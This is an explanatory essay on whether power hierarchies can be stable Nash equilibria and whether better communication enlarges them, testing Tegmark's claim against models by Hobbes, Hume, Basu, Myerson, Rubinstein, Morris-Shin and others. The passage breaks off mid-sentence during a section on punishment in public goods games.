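# Can power hierarchies be stable equilibria, and does better communication make them larger?

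## The claim, and the game theory needed to judge it

A power hierarchy is an arrangement of agents in two or more levels, in which those higher up direct those below and can reward or punish them. Examples include an army, a state that taxes its citizens, and a firm whose managers can dismiss staff. Political philosophers have long asked why those at the bottom obey, since they usually far outnumber those at the top. Since the mid-twentieth century, economists and political scientists have posed the same question in terms of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each agent's best choice depends on what the others choose.

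The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) argued in *Life 3.0* that intelligent entities organise themselves into power hierarchies that are Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Tegmark added that better communication and transport let these hierarchies grow, perhaps eventually to cosmic size.

### Tegmark's argument

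The argument, in chapter 4 of the book, starts from the observation that cells, people, organisations and nations all collaborate and compete at several levels at once. Some cells merged into multicellular organisms and gave up part of their power to a central brain. People gave up power to chiefs, bosses and governments, and some groups then gave up power to a higher body, as the member states of the European Union did.

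Tegmark begins with equals, who have an incentive to cooperate wherever cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. In a large group, however, a cheater can enjoy the benefits of cooperation and leave the costs to everyone else. It may therefore be in everyone's interest to hand some power to a higher level that can punish cheaters. Citizens let a government enforce laws, for example, and a body's immune system kills cells that turn cancerous. Tegmark adds that the hierarchy lasts only if the equilibrium holds between levels as well as within them, because citizens who get too little in return for their obedience may overthrow the government.

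In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that cooperation needs an enforcer, an agent or body that punishes those who disobey or cheat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry reconstructs his reasoning, people who fear that others will break their promises hire an agent, the government, to punish people enough that breaking a promise is worse for them than keeping it. An army applies the same reasoning when it shoots deserters. Hobbes also concluded that the enforcer must be a single ruler with undivided power, but few political theorists now agree. Tegmark doesn't agree either, and allows for many kinds of hierarchy. Some run mainly on fear and others mainly on benefits. They also differ in how easily people can leave, since employees can usually quit a company but citizens of North Korea cannot leave their country.

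Tegmark's case that hierarchies grow is mostly historical. New transport makes coordination more valuable, since distant parties have more to gain from each other, and new communication makes it easier. Signalling between neighbouring cells made small multicellular organisms possible. Circulatory and nervous systems then allowed large animals, language allowed villages, and later inventions allowed the empires of antiquity. He treats globalisation as the latest stage of this trend. He also names forces that work against it. Surveillance strengthens superiors, but cryptography and a free online press can strengthen individuals, and coordinating over long distances without need is wasteful.

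The question contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The existence claim is that power hierarchies can be stable equilibria. The growth claim is that better communication and transport make them larger. Hierarchies might be stable only at the size of a village, or empires might spread with every new road and still be fragile. The growth claim is also ambiguous. When Tegmark restates it in chapter 6, he writes of how large hierarchies "can grow", which concerns their maximum size, whereas the trend he describes in chapter 4 concerns what has actually happened. "Larger" may also mean more members, more territory or more levels, which need not increase together.

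### One agent at a time

Written out, the definition of a Nash equilibrium compares payoffs. Let u_i be the payoff of agent i, s_i* its equilibrium strategy, and s_−i* the equilibrium strategies of everyone else. The set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative strategy s_i,

u_i(s_i*, s_−i*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_−i*).

Tegmark instead describes an equilibrium as a situation in which "any party would be worse off if they altered their strategy". This is a strict Nash equilibrium, which requires > instead of ≥ for every alternative strategy.

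The difference matters for hierarchies that rely on threats. As long as everyone obeys, no threat has to be carried out, so a guard who would punish disobedience gets the same payoff as one who has privately decided not to. Because the guard could switch strategies without being worse off, such a hierarchy is a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one. Taken literally, Tegmark's wording would exclude all such hierarchies. He surely didn't mean that, so the ordinary definition is the one to use.

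A larger difficulty is that many games have several equilibria. In a game called Hi-lo, two players each pick one of two options. If both pick the first they get 10 each, if both pick the second they get 1 each, and if their choices differ they get nothing. Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria, including the worse one. Even sensible people don't always reach the better equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Ross and LaCasse (1995). Drivers in some cities race through yellow lights and pause when the light turns green, while drivers in others slow down on yellow and go immediately on green. Each habit is an equilibrium, since a driver who breaks with it alone risks a collision. The second habit lets more cars turn at each change of the lights, but the first is found in far more cities.

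Proving that a hierarchy is an equilibrium doesn't show whether a flatter one, or no hierarchy at all, would be just as stable. Tegmark himself writes of an abundance of possible equilibria. The one a group ends up in depends largely on what its members expect of one another.

### Repetition and credible threats

Most obedience happens in ongoing relationships, and repetition changes what can be an equilibrium. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one version, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

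Now suppose the same two players meet repeatedly. The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on a payoff one period later, compared with the same payoff now. A payoff of x in every period from the next one onwards is worth δx/(1 − δ) today. Suppose each player follows the Grim strategy of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 1 now and future payoffs worth δ/(1 − δ), while a player who defects gets 2 now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when 1 + δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, when δ is at least 1/2. δ is higher when players are more patient, and lower when the relationship is more likely to end or the wait between rounds is longer.

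The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this kind of cooperation needs an uncertain end and reasonably good information, and both conditions bear directly on hierarchies. If the players know which round is the last, they will defect in it because no punishment can follow. They will then defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. With poor information, four firms that have agreed to restrict supply may see the market price fall and be unable to tell whether one of them cheated or customers bought less. If they retaliate when nobody cheated, and then repay each defection with another, they can become trapped in endless reprisals.

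If players are patient enough, though, repeated play can sustain almost any division of payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. A family of results called the folk theorem shows this under fairly general conditions. Hierarchies can therefore be equilibria, but so can equality and mutual plunder, so the claim that hierarchies can be equilibria is informative only under stricter tests.

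Subgame perfection is one such test. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose threats and promises would be worth carrying out if the occasion arose. Plain Nash equilibrium checks only the course that play actually takes, so it can depend on a threat that the agent wouldn't carry out. To find a subgame-perfect equilibrium in a game with a definite end, one starts from the last possible decision, works out what the agent there would do, and reasons backwards. For a hierarchy, the test is whether the enforcer would still want to punish disobedience once it had happened, despite the trouble of doing so.

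Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who shared the Nobel prize for work on the design of institutions, denied in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), that Nash equilibria enforce themselves. He pointed out that the usual argument that they do assumes players consider only the moves the rules permit. In what he called the true game, players can also cheat, and guards can take bribes. An equilibrium among the legal moves may no longer be an equilibrium once the illegal ones are included.

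A second guard can watch the first, but then someone must watch the second, and so on, seemingly without end. Hurwicz saw several ways out. Some officials are honest, and voters can remove those who are not. He also described a circle of three guards: the first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. The circle works only if watching produces honest behaviour, which is a large assumption. But it avoids an infinitely tall hierarchy, because the guard at the top answers to one lower down.

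### Groups that act together

A million citizens who stop paying taxes together may bring down the government, even though any one of them might go to prison for stopping alone. Overthrow, Tegmark's example of a hierarchy that fails, is typically a joint deviation of this kind, but Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. His condition that the equilibrium hold between levels is therefore stronger than the concept he uses to express it.

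Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, studied players who can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. They argued that an agreement among such players must be a Nash equilibrium, but that this is not enough, because a group might plausibly deviate together in a way that benefits all its members. The most demanding remedy is strong equilibrium, proposed by Robert Aumann in 1959, in which no group of any size has a joint deviation that makes every member better off. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, and both players would be better off if they switched to cooperation together.

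Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, explain why this requirement is too strict. The switch to cooperation would not last, since either player would then gain by defecting. A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand deviations that are self-enforcing. Any deviation by a single player counts as self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger group counts if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits its own members. By this standard, mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stable. Likewise, a conspiracy against a ruler is no threat if each conspirator would do better by betraying the rest.

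Moreno and Wooders use three-player matching pennies to show how a private conversation can upset a Nash equilibrium. Three players choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two; otherwise player 3 wins two and the others lose one each. It is a Nash equilibrium for players 1 and 2 to choose heads while player 3 chooses tails, since neither player 1 nor player 2 can produce a match alone. Together they can, by both switching to tails. Moreno and Wooders show that a pact of this kind upsets every Nash equilibrium of the game. An arrangement that does survive has players 1 and 2 making the same choice, heads or tails with equal chance, while player 3 chooses at random, so everyone breaks even on average.

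Not every group can form, however. With n agents there are 2^n − 1 possible groups, over a million for only twenty agents, and most of them will never meet. *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures* (Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya, 2019) defines stability relative to the groups that are able to act. Communication is one limit, because a proposal that has to travel through a network may never arrive if someone along the way would be harmed by it and so has reason not to pass it on. The paper also defines a "laminar" equilibrium, in which any two groups that can act are either separate or nested one inside the other, like the corps, legions and brigades of an army. Even this restriction does not guarantee stability. In a class of games where agents choose among resources that get worse as more agents use them, a laminar equilibrium always exists if there are two resources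 or if all the resources are identical, but it may not exist otherwise.

In the framework of Caskurlu and colleagues, an arrangement must pass a test for each group that can act. Better horizontal communication, meaning messages among subordinates, lets more groups act, so it can only reduce the number of stable arrangements. Under coalition-proofness, the effect can go either way, because a new subgroup may also break up a plot. Vertical communication, meaning the orders, reports and surveillance that pass between a ruler and subordinates, can help the ruler detect and punish disobedience. The growth claim doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of communication, and a technology that improves both may have opposing effects.

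### A producer, a guard and a ruler

A small example with invented numbers brings these tests together. Each period, a producer makes 10 and owes a ruler a tax of 4. If the producer pays, the ruler is supposed to give 2 to a guard and keep 2. If the producer withholds the tax, the guard gets no wage that period and can impose a punishment that costs the producer 8 and the guard 1.

| What happens in a period | Producer | Guard | Ruler |
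|---|---|---|---|
| Producer pays the tax, ruler pays the guard | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Producer pays the tax, ruler keeps the wage | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Producer withholds, guard punishes | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Producer withholds, guard does nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the three meet only once, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the guard threatens to punish, the producer pays, and the ruler keeps all 4. But the guard would not carry out the threat if the producer withheld the tax, because the guard would have to spend 1 to punish and would get nothing for it. The equilibrium is therefore not subgame-perfect.

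Repeating the game can make the threat credible. Suppose all three share a discount factor δ and see everything that happens, and obedience ends for good if the guard ever fails to punish or the ruler ever fails to pay. The producer compares 6 with 2 and obeys. A guard who has to punish gives up 1 now to keep a wage of 2 in every later period, which is worthwhile if 1 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3. A ruler who withholds the wage gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later period, so paying is worthwhile if 2 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2. The hierarchy is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium when δ ≥ 1/2. No fourth agent has to guard the ruler, because the guard will stop working and the producer will stop paying if the ruler withholds the wage, much as in Hurwicz's circle.

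At a discount factor of 0.4, the hierarchy fails because the ruler would rather keep the money than pay the guard. The guard would punish if he could count on the wage, but once the others foresee that the ruler won't pay, they stop obeying. Cutting the wage to 1.55 would preserve the hierarchy, because the ruler would gain less by withholding it and the guard would still earn enough to do the work. Below a discount factor of about 0.39, no fixed wage satisfies both. The calculation also assumes that the producer learns at once when the ruler has cheated the guard. If the producer learns one period later, the ruler can collect the full tax twice, and the minimum discount factor that sustains the hierarchy at the original wage rises from 0.5 to about 0.71.

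Joint deviations are more dangerous. Suppose the producer and the guard agree in private that the producer will pay the guard 2.5 directly and the ruler nothing. The producer then keeps 7.5 instead of 6, and the guard earns 2.5 instead of 2. This agreement can last because the guard still has reason to punish a producer who stops paying, provided δ is at least 2/7, and the producer still prefers paying to being punished. So a subgame-perfect hierarchy can fail once two of its members can bargain with each other. Here, another hierarchy replaces it, with the guard on top. To stay in power, the ruler must be able to block the bargain or offer something the guard cannot.

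There is also an equilibrium in which nobody obeys. The producer expects no punishment and keeps the 10. The guard expects no wage and does not punish. The ruler expects no later taxes and would not pay a guard even after receiving one tax payment. Nobody gains by changing course alone, whatever the discount factor, so this equilibrium exists even when the hierarchy is also stable. In this example the hierarchy creates nothing and only moves income upwards, leaving the producer worse off by 4 in every period, so its stability is not evidence that subordinates benefit.

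The producer might want the hierarchy. Suppose raiders would take 5 of the producer's 10 if there were no guard, and the hierarchy keeps them away. The producer then has 6 under the ruler and 5 without, and so has good reason to want the ruler, as Tegmark and Hobbes suppose. But the conditions for stability don't change. The producer still compares 6 with 2, and the thresholds for the guard and the ruler are still 1/3 and 1/2.

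## Models in which obedience rests on what people expect of each other

In the example of the producer, the guard and the ruler, obedience and universal disobedience were both equilibria, and only the expectations differed. Several economists have used this idea to build models in which a ruler's power consists largely of people's beliefs about one another.

### Power as opinion

The idea is much older than game theory. The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since "Force is always on the side of the governed". He concluded that rulers, even despots, have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, he wrote, but he had to lead his own soldiers, the Mamluks, by their opinion.

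Hume argued that fear and self-interest can strengthen an authority but can't create one. A tyrant's own strength reaches only a short way, so nobody would fear him if he had nothing else. People fear him because of their own beliefs or because of "the presumed opinion of others". Similarly, a ruler can attract people with favours only if they already expect him to have the authority to grant them.

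In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy* (2022), the economist Kaushik Basu restated this view in game-theoretic terms. Drivers keep to the speed limit because they expect the police to fine speeders, and the police fine speeders because they expect their superiors to punish them if they don't. Everyone further along this chain is also acting on what they expect of others. For Basu, a law works by creating a focal point, an outcome that people choose from several possible equilibria because they expect one another to choose it.

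In his account, a leader is a focal person. Suppose a battalion comes under sudden attack and each soldier must run up one of ten nearby hills. They win only if they all climb the same hill, and they have no time to discuss which one. If they named a commander beforehand, each soldier will run where the commander points because each expects the others to do the same, even if the commander has no way to punish disobedience.

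These soldiers all want to end up together, so they lose little by obeying. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, by the economist Roger Myerson (2008), gives an example in which obeying leaves one person with nothing. Two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. If one claims the harvest and the other gives way, the claimant gets r and the other gets nothing. If both claim, they fight and each loses k. With nothing to distinguish them, they may each claim with probability r/(r + k), in which case their expected losses from fighting equal their expected gains from harvesting. A recognised leader can instead name one of them as the rightful claimant. That peasant claims because he expects the other to give way, and the other gives way because he expects a fight if he doesn't, so both obey without outside enforcement.

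The favoured peasant would pay up to r for the leader's decision, so a secure leader can collect the whole gain from keeping the peace and leave the peasants no better off than before. A convention that the first to arrive gets the harvest would keep the peace just as well, and the peasants wouldn't have to pay a leader. Basu's case for leaders applies to situations too sudden or unfamiliar for a convention to cover, but a ripe field is neither sudden nor unfamiliar. Myerson's example shows that a profitable position of command can be an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the peasants need a leader.

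Treating law as a focal point also suggests a way to break up private bargains like the one between the producer and the guard. Basu points out that a law that punishes both sides of a bribe gives both a reason to hide it (reported in Kelley 2018, *Law and society rely upon a 'Republic of Belief'*). If the law fines only the taker, the giver has no reason to keep the secret.

### The Incarceration Game

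Basu also used the theory to show how a ruler whom everybody opposes might stay in power. In his Incarceration Game, a tyrant rules 10 million citizens and will fall if at least one million of them protest. The citizens have already agreed on a day and an hour to protest. Each gets 100 from the satisfaction of taking part, whether or not the tyrant falls, and 0 from staying silent, so Basu sets aside the temptation to let others do the protesting. Going to jail is a loss of 200, but the jail has room for only 10 people. A citizen who expects to go to jail with probability p gains 100 − 200p from protesting, so he or she stays at home if p is at least 1/2.

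The tyrant can choose among several threats.

| Threat | Citizens who stay at home | Citizens who protest |
|---|---|---|
| Jail 10 protesters at random | 0 | 10,000,000 |
| Jail 10 named people if they protest | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Name 20 people and jail 10 of those who protest | 20 | 9,999,980 |
| Jail the 10 oldest protesters | 10,000,000 | 0 |

Threatening to jail protesters at random fails because each of 10 million protesters has only a one-in-a-million chance of going to jail, an expected loss of 0.0002. Threatening named people deters only those on the list, and if the list has more than 20 names, the risk to each falls below 1/2.

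In the last threat, the same 10 jail places go to the oldest protesters. Suppose no two citizens are the same age and everyone knows the order. The 10 oldest citizens would certainly go to jail if they protested, so they stay at home. The next 10 can work out that they would then be the oldest protesters, so they stay at home too. The same reasoning applies to each group of 10 after them, down to the teenagers. Nobody protests, so the tyrant never has to jail anyone.

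Universal silence is also an equilibrium under the random threat, because anyone who protested alone would certainly go to jail. Everybody protesting is a second equilibrium, and the citizens select it by agreeing on a date. Threatening to arrest the oldest protesters first removes this second equilibrium. It also protects silence against joint deviations, because the 10 oldest members of any group that protested together would be worse off. Silence is therefore a strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense, a condition few hierarchies could meet.

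This result depends on Basu's assumption that the 10 oldest protesters stay in jail for life even if the protest overthrows the ruler. If a new government would free them, the oldest citizen has little to fear from a protest that everybody joins, and mass protest becomes an equilibrium again. The threat is much stronger if the ruler can do irreversible harm before he falls, for instance by having troops shoot the people at the front.

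### Long chains of reasoning

Each step of the argument removes 10 citizens, so it takes a million steps to silence them all. The tyrant needs only 900,001 steps, since he just has to keep the crowd below one million. The argument also seems to require common knowledge of the threat, of everyone's age and of everyone's rationality, meaning that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

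Basu replies that common knowledge is sufficient but not necessary. Only an infinite population would require every layer of people knowing what others know, and a rough idea of who would be arrested first may be enough to keep cautious people at home. A ruler can also shorten the chain of reasoning by threatening groups. He might divide the citizens into 500,000 groups of 20, or announce that he will arrest opposition leaders first, then journalists, then some other category. He could instead announce that he will arrest only the eldest protester. That message is easier to spread, but it makes the chain ten times longer, because each step now removes only one person.

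The group version requires very little reasoning from the people in it. *Trump Brings the Incarceration Game to America* (Basu, 2025) describes a country of 1,000 adults with 100 jail places and ten groups of 100, in which half the population must protest to depose the leader. Once six groups have dropped out, the leader is safe, because only 400 people are left to protest. Basu was writing about the Trump administration's attempts to bring mortgage-fraud charges against prominent critics. His remedy was equal treatment under the law, because a ruler can't put his targets in order if everyone guilty of an offence faces the same consequences. He also cites Belarus as a country where a ruler silenced a hostile majority, but he doesn't show that people there reasoned in this way.

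The number of steps may be a smaller obstacle than it appears, since a short proof by induction covers all million cases. But a young citizen must be confident that millions of older people have accepted the proof and will act on it. People who protest no matter what they are threatened with destroy that confidence. Basu concedes this, and names Gandhi, Havel, Mandela and Martin Luther King as examples of such people.

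Very few such people are needed to bring down the tyrant. Suppose 20 of them are spread evenly by age among the 10 million citizens, and everyone knows they will march. The 10 oldest fill the jail. The tenth oldest is near the middle of the age ranking, so about five million younger citizens can join without risk, and the tyrant falls.

Jehiel and Leduc (2026), in *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where activists decide one after another whether to join a movement. A government that commits to punishing the first person to join can deter everyone with a single punishment, because nobody wants to be first. Fearless activists, however, join anyway and use up the punishments, and once none are left everybody joins. The government therefore needs more punishments than there are fearless activists, unless it can tell who is fearless, in which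 case it can leave them alone and save its punishments for people who respond to threats. This suggests that a punishment list that begins with opposition leaders may be badly designed, since they are probably harder to frighten than most people and could use up the punishments.

More intelligent citizens would follow the induction more easily and be better able to predict that others had followed it too, so the threat would work better among agents who all value their freedom above the protest. Greater intelligence wouldn't help the ruler against agents with other values, or against those able to bind themselves in advance to protest. It could also work against the ruler. *King of the Hill* (2016) discusses an old puzzle about a sleeping lamb and a line of lions. A lion that eats falls asleep, and the next lion may then eat it. A single lion eats the lamb. If there are two, the first holds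 back for fear of the second. If there are three, the first can eat safely, because the second will hold back for fear of the third. The lamb survives only if the number of lions is even. The same logic applies to a dictator surrounded by ambitious ministers, and if they all reasoned perfectly, appointing one more minister could bring him down.

### Why supporters must be able to talk

The tyrant in the Incarceration Game needs people to make the arrests, just as Hume's sultan needed the Mamluks. Myerson asks how a leader recruits such people. Before he wins power, he can only promise to pay them. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money, and no court can force him to pay.

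In Myerson's model, an island yields a steady income to whoever rules it. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler needs captains to help defeat each one. The captains bear a cost every time they fight. A leader with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability n^s/(n^s + m^s), where s measures how much numbers matter in battle. In his numerical example, with a year as the unit of time, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, each battle costs a captain 5, future income is discounted at 5% a year, and s is 1.5. If both sides have 30 captains, each captain will fight only for an income of at least 2.5 a year, so the ruler pays out 75 of his 90.

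A ruler who keeps paying his captains can expect future income worth 100 in total, allowing for the chance of defeat. If he instead keeps everything until the next challenger removes him, he can expect 360. Whether he keeps paying depends on how the captains communicate.

An absolute ruler, in Myerson's definition, has captains who talk only to him. If he cheats some of them, those captains desert him, but the rest don't find out and keep fighting. Everyone can foresee this cheating, so in the example he can't recruit anybody to fight a rival who has more than about 12 captains. The limit is higher if the captains meet regularly at a court and all withdraw their support when one complains. If the ruler then remains safe until the next challenger arrives, the limit rises only to about 16. If the loss of confidence brings an immediate challenge, cheating is worth 0 to him instead of 360, and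 he can recruit against rivals with up to 38 captains. With this stronger kind of court, every contender has 30 captains in equilibrium.

A leader therefore gains by giving his supporters the means to overthrow him, which they can use only if they can communicate with one another. The producer in the earlier example had a similar role, since the hierarchy was easier to sustain when he learned of the ruler's cheating at once. Myerson adds that each captain may lead followers of his own, who need the same assurance, so the arrangement can repeat down several levels.

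The captains could use their court to demand more than the minimum. If they insist on equal shares, each new member becomes expensive, and the equilibrium force falls from 30 to 18. Models of splits within ruling groups, discussed later, cover such conflicts in detail.

Stalin is a difficulty for this theory because he terrorised his own courtiers and died in office. Myerson replies that an established tyrant can create enough suspicion among his supporters to prevent them from acting together, but that nobody would have helped him to power if they had foreseen this. He regards such regimes as exceptions that arise from mistaken expectations, and notes that the Soviet elite secured its privileges after Stalin's death. This is a reasonable account of how tyrants rise, but it also implies that a ruler already in power may last for decades by keeping his supporters from talking to each other,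 as long as no serious challenger tests their loyalty.

### Messages and signals among citizens

Subjects who want to overthrow a ruler also have to coordinate, and ordinary messages may not be enough. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) gives an extreme example, retold here as a revolt. Two groups of dissidents can win only if both rise on a day when the garrison is away, and it rarely is. A group that rises alone loses more than it would gain from a joint success. Only the first group can see whether the garrison has left. If it has, that group's computer sends a message, the other group's computer automatically confirms it, the first confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does.

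Rubinstein proved that in a game of this kind neither group ever rises, however many messages get through. If the second group receives nothing, it stays put, because the garrison is probably at home. If the first group sends its message and gets no confirmation, either the message or the reply got lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost (about 50.3%), because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. The second group has therefore probably heard nothing and will stay put, which makes rising too risky for the first group. The same argument applies after every later message.

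Even a thousand confirmations would not create common knowledge, but a broadcast that both groups hear together could create it at once. Laboratory experiments, discussed later, test how far people actually reason about each other's beliefs. The citizens' silence in the Incarceration Game also depends on a long chain of beliefs about beliefs, so unreliable communication can weaken a ruler's threat as well as a plan to revolt.

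Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied what happens when each person has slightly different information. Their 1998 model concerned attacks on currencies, but its structure also fits revolts. A regime of strength θ falls if at least a share θ of the citizens revolt. Each citizen who revolts loses c either way, and gains 1 if the regime falls. If everyone knows θ exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which everyone revolts and another in which no one does.

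If each citizen sees θ with a small private error and has no other information, only one equilibrium remains, in which citizens revolt if the regime looks weaker to them than some cutoff. A citizen at the cutoff can't tell whether most others saw a weaker regime or a stronger one, so she regards every turnout from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches θ is then 1 − θ, and revolting is worthwhile if this is at least c. Regimes weaker than 1 − c fall and the others survive. If c is 0.4, for example, the dividing line is 0.6.

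Private information thus makes a regime's survival depend on its actual strength. A sufficiently precise public signal undoes this because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it, so the same regime could again either survive or fall. The outcome can therefore depend as much on whether information is public or private as on how accurate it is.

A regime can also tamper with the information. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Chris Edmond, 2013) models a regime that can spend resources to look stronger than it is. Citizens know that it may be exaggerating but can't see by how much. In the model, the regime becomes harder to overthrow if each news source becomes precise enough while the number of sources stays the same. It becomes easier to overthrow if the number of sources grows and distorting them takes more resources, unless controlling many sources takes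 few more resources than controlling a few. Giving people a sharper picture of the same state television could therefore have the opposite effect from giving them more channels.

### The dictator's dilemma

Rulers also have an information problem, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him about what they think, so a more powerful dictator may have more reason to be afraid. In December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu was visibly shocked when a crowd that his officials had assembled in Bucharest jeered his speech, and he was dead within four days.

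*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models when this follows. A popular ruler always receives public praise. An unpopular ruler is more likely to receive it the more repressive the state is, because more people hide their views. The ruler can mobilise his security forces, which always defeats a challenge and takes fewer resources in a more repressive state. If he doesn't, an opposition that knows no more than he does decides whether to challenge him, and a challenge succeeds if he is unpopular.

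To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose power is worth 1 to each side, a challenge lowers the opposition's payoff by 0.4, and the ruler has a 30% chance of being popular before anyone says anything. The table shows what happens when the ruler hears praise.

| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler hears praise | Chance that a praised ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising | Outcome |
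|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 68% | 0.9 | He doesn't mobilise, and the opposition doesn't challenge |
| Moderate | 50% | 46% | 0.7 | He doesn't mobilise, the opposition challenges, and he falls 54% of the time |
| High | 90% | 32% | 0.1 | He mobilises, and the opposition doesn't challenge |

Wintrobe's conclusion fits a moderately repressive ruler. A highly repressive ruler knows even less about his popularity, but he can safely act as if everyone hated him. When a ruler hears criticism instead of praise, he knows he is unpopular, mobilises and survives. Honest reports from below would therefore protect him, but he gets fewer of them as he becomes more repressive.

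Gehlbach and colleagues find that partly rigged elections can help a ruler stay in power. In their moderate case, the ruler's best plan is an election that he always wins if he is popular and wins 57% of the time if he isn't. A victory is then just credible enough as a sign of popularity to deter the opposition from challenging him, and his chance of survival rises from 46% to 77%.

The model also assumes that the security forces obey and win whenever the ruler calls on them. Hume and Myerson thought this obedience was what needed explaining. If soldiers doubt that the ruler will last, a highly repressive state may be less secure than it appears in the table.

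### Vertical against horizontal

In these models, vertical and horizontal communication have different effects, and the effect of horizontal communication depends on who is talking. Communication among captains allows a ruler to recruit a larger force, while communication among citizens may allow them to bring him down. Basu gives the example of Amira Yahyaoui, a Tunisian dissident who organised protests over the internet from exile in France in 2010, so that activists would take to the streets at the same time. The president, Ben Ali, fled in January 2011. A network open to everyone lets both captains and citizens communicate, so its effect on the size of a hierarchy isn't obvious in advance.

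Jehiel and Leduc show that speed matters too by letting activists join a protest one at a time. In their basic model, everyone can see how many have joined, and the government can strike once, immediately after any new arrival, punishing a limited number of protesters at random. Suppose there are 10 jail places, as in Basu, and a benefit of 100 from a protest that everyone eventually joins, with the pain of jail set at 205 to avoid a tie. With 21 people in the protest, the expected pain is about 98, which is too little to deter anyone. The government therefore strikes once 20 have joined, because it has nothing to gain by waiting. The twentieth person foresees this, expects a pain of 102.5, and stays at home. At most 19 people join, however many share the grievance. If a protest needs at least 20 people to be worth joining, nobody joins.

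The random threat that failed against 10 million simultaneous protesters can thus contain a movement that grows visibly. Both sides must be patient, and the government must gain at least a little from punishing. More jail places can even allow a larger protest, because the threat stays effective for longer and the government delays using it.

The outcome also depends on how fast the government reacts. In a version of the model where the government can punish one person at a time but may have to wait for an opportunity, a government that is slow compared with the activists faces a large crowd before it can act. Everybody joins because each person's risk is small. A sufficiently fast government can again hold the movement down. Phones can help people gather within an hour, but cameras can alert the police within minutes, so the result depends on which side gains more speed. Good records can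 make up for slowness, because a government that has committed itself to punishing the first offender can take longer to do it if online posts carry a time stamp.

Keeping people ignorant of each other's actions can also backfire. Jehiel and Leduc consider activists who get only a rough signal of how many others have joined, while the government knows the exact number. The government may then delay punishment to avoid revealing that the protest has grown too large for the threat to work. The activists eventually guess this, and in some equilibria almost everyone very probably joins. The government would do better if the activists knew the true size of a small protest, because they would see that the threat still applied to them. They would need to learn the number from an independent source they believed, because the government would have an incentive to lie about it.

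## Models in which members hand power to an enforcer or a leader

In Tegmark's account, hierarchies can begin without a tyrant because the members hand power to a punisher. For this to work, the members must be better off with the punisher than without one, and the punisher must have a reason to punish. Economists and biologists have modelled both conditions.

### Free riders of the first and second order

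*A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups* (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone, 2010) starts from a public goods game, in which each member of a group can contribute to something they all share. In its main example, a contributor gives up 1 and produces 2, which the group divides equally. In a group of five, a contributor gets back only 0.4 from their own contribution, a net loss of 0.6. If all five contribute, each ends up with 1, but a member who holds back while the other four contribute gets 1.6. Everyone has the same incentive to hold back, so nobody contributes and everyone gets 0.

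Punishment can remove the temptation to free ride. Suppose some members act as monitors. Each monitor contributes, spends 0.05 a round to check every other member, and spends 0.15 to inflict a loss of 1.5 on anyone who didn't contribute. That loss is larger than the 0.6 saved by not contributing, so a free rider contributes from then on. The group stays together for ten rounds on average.

However, other members may contribute but leave the checking and punishing to the monitors. Economists call this second-order free-riding, because these members benefit from enforcement without doing any of it. In a group of five where everyone contributes, such a member earns 1 a round, while a monitor spends 0.2 on checking and earns 0.8. In evolutionary models like this one, behaviour with a higher payoff spreads because people copy it or pass it on to more children. Monitors therefore become rarer until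 free riders have little to fear and return.

Small groups in the model can settle into a mixture of types, but in larger groups the number of monitors falls towards zero because each has more people to watch. Under Hooper and colleagues' formula, a lone monitor among people who contribute only after a punishment does better in groups of up to 13 members, but not in larger ones.

If members also punish second-order free riders, who contribute but leave punishment to others, someone must then punish those who fail to do that. Second-order free riders are also hard to spot when everybody contributes, because nobody has an occasion to punish. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) studies a punishment fund as a solution. Members pay into the fund before the game starts, much as taxpayers pay for a police force, so anyone can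 see who hasn't paid.

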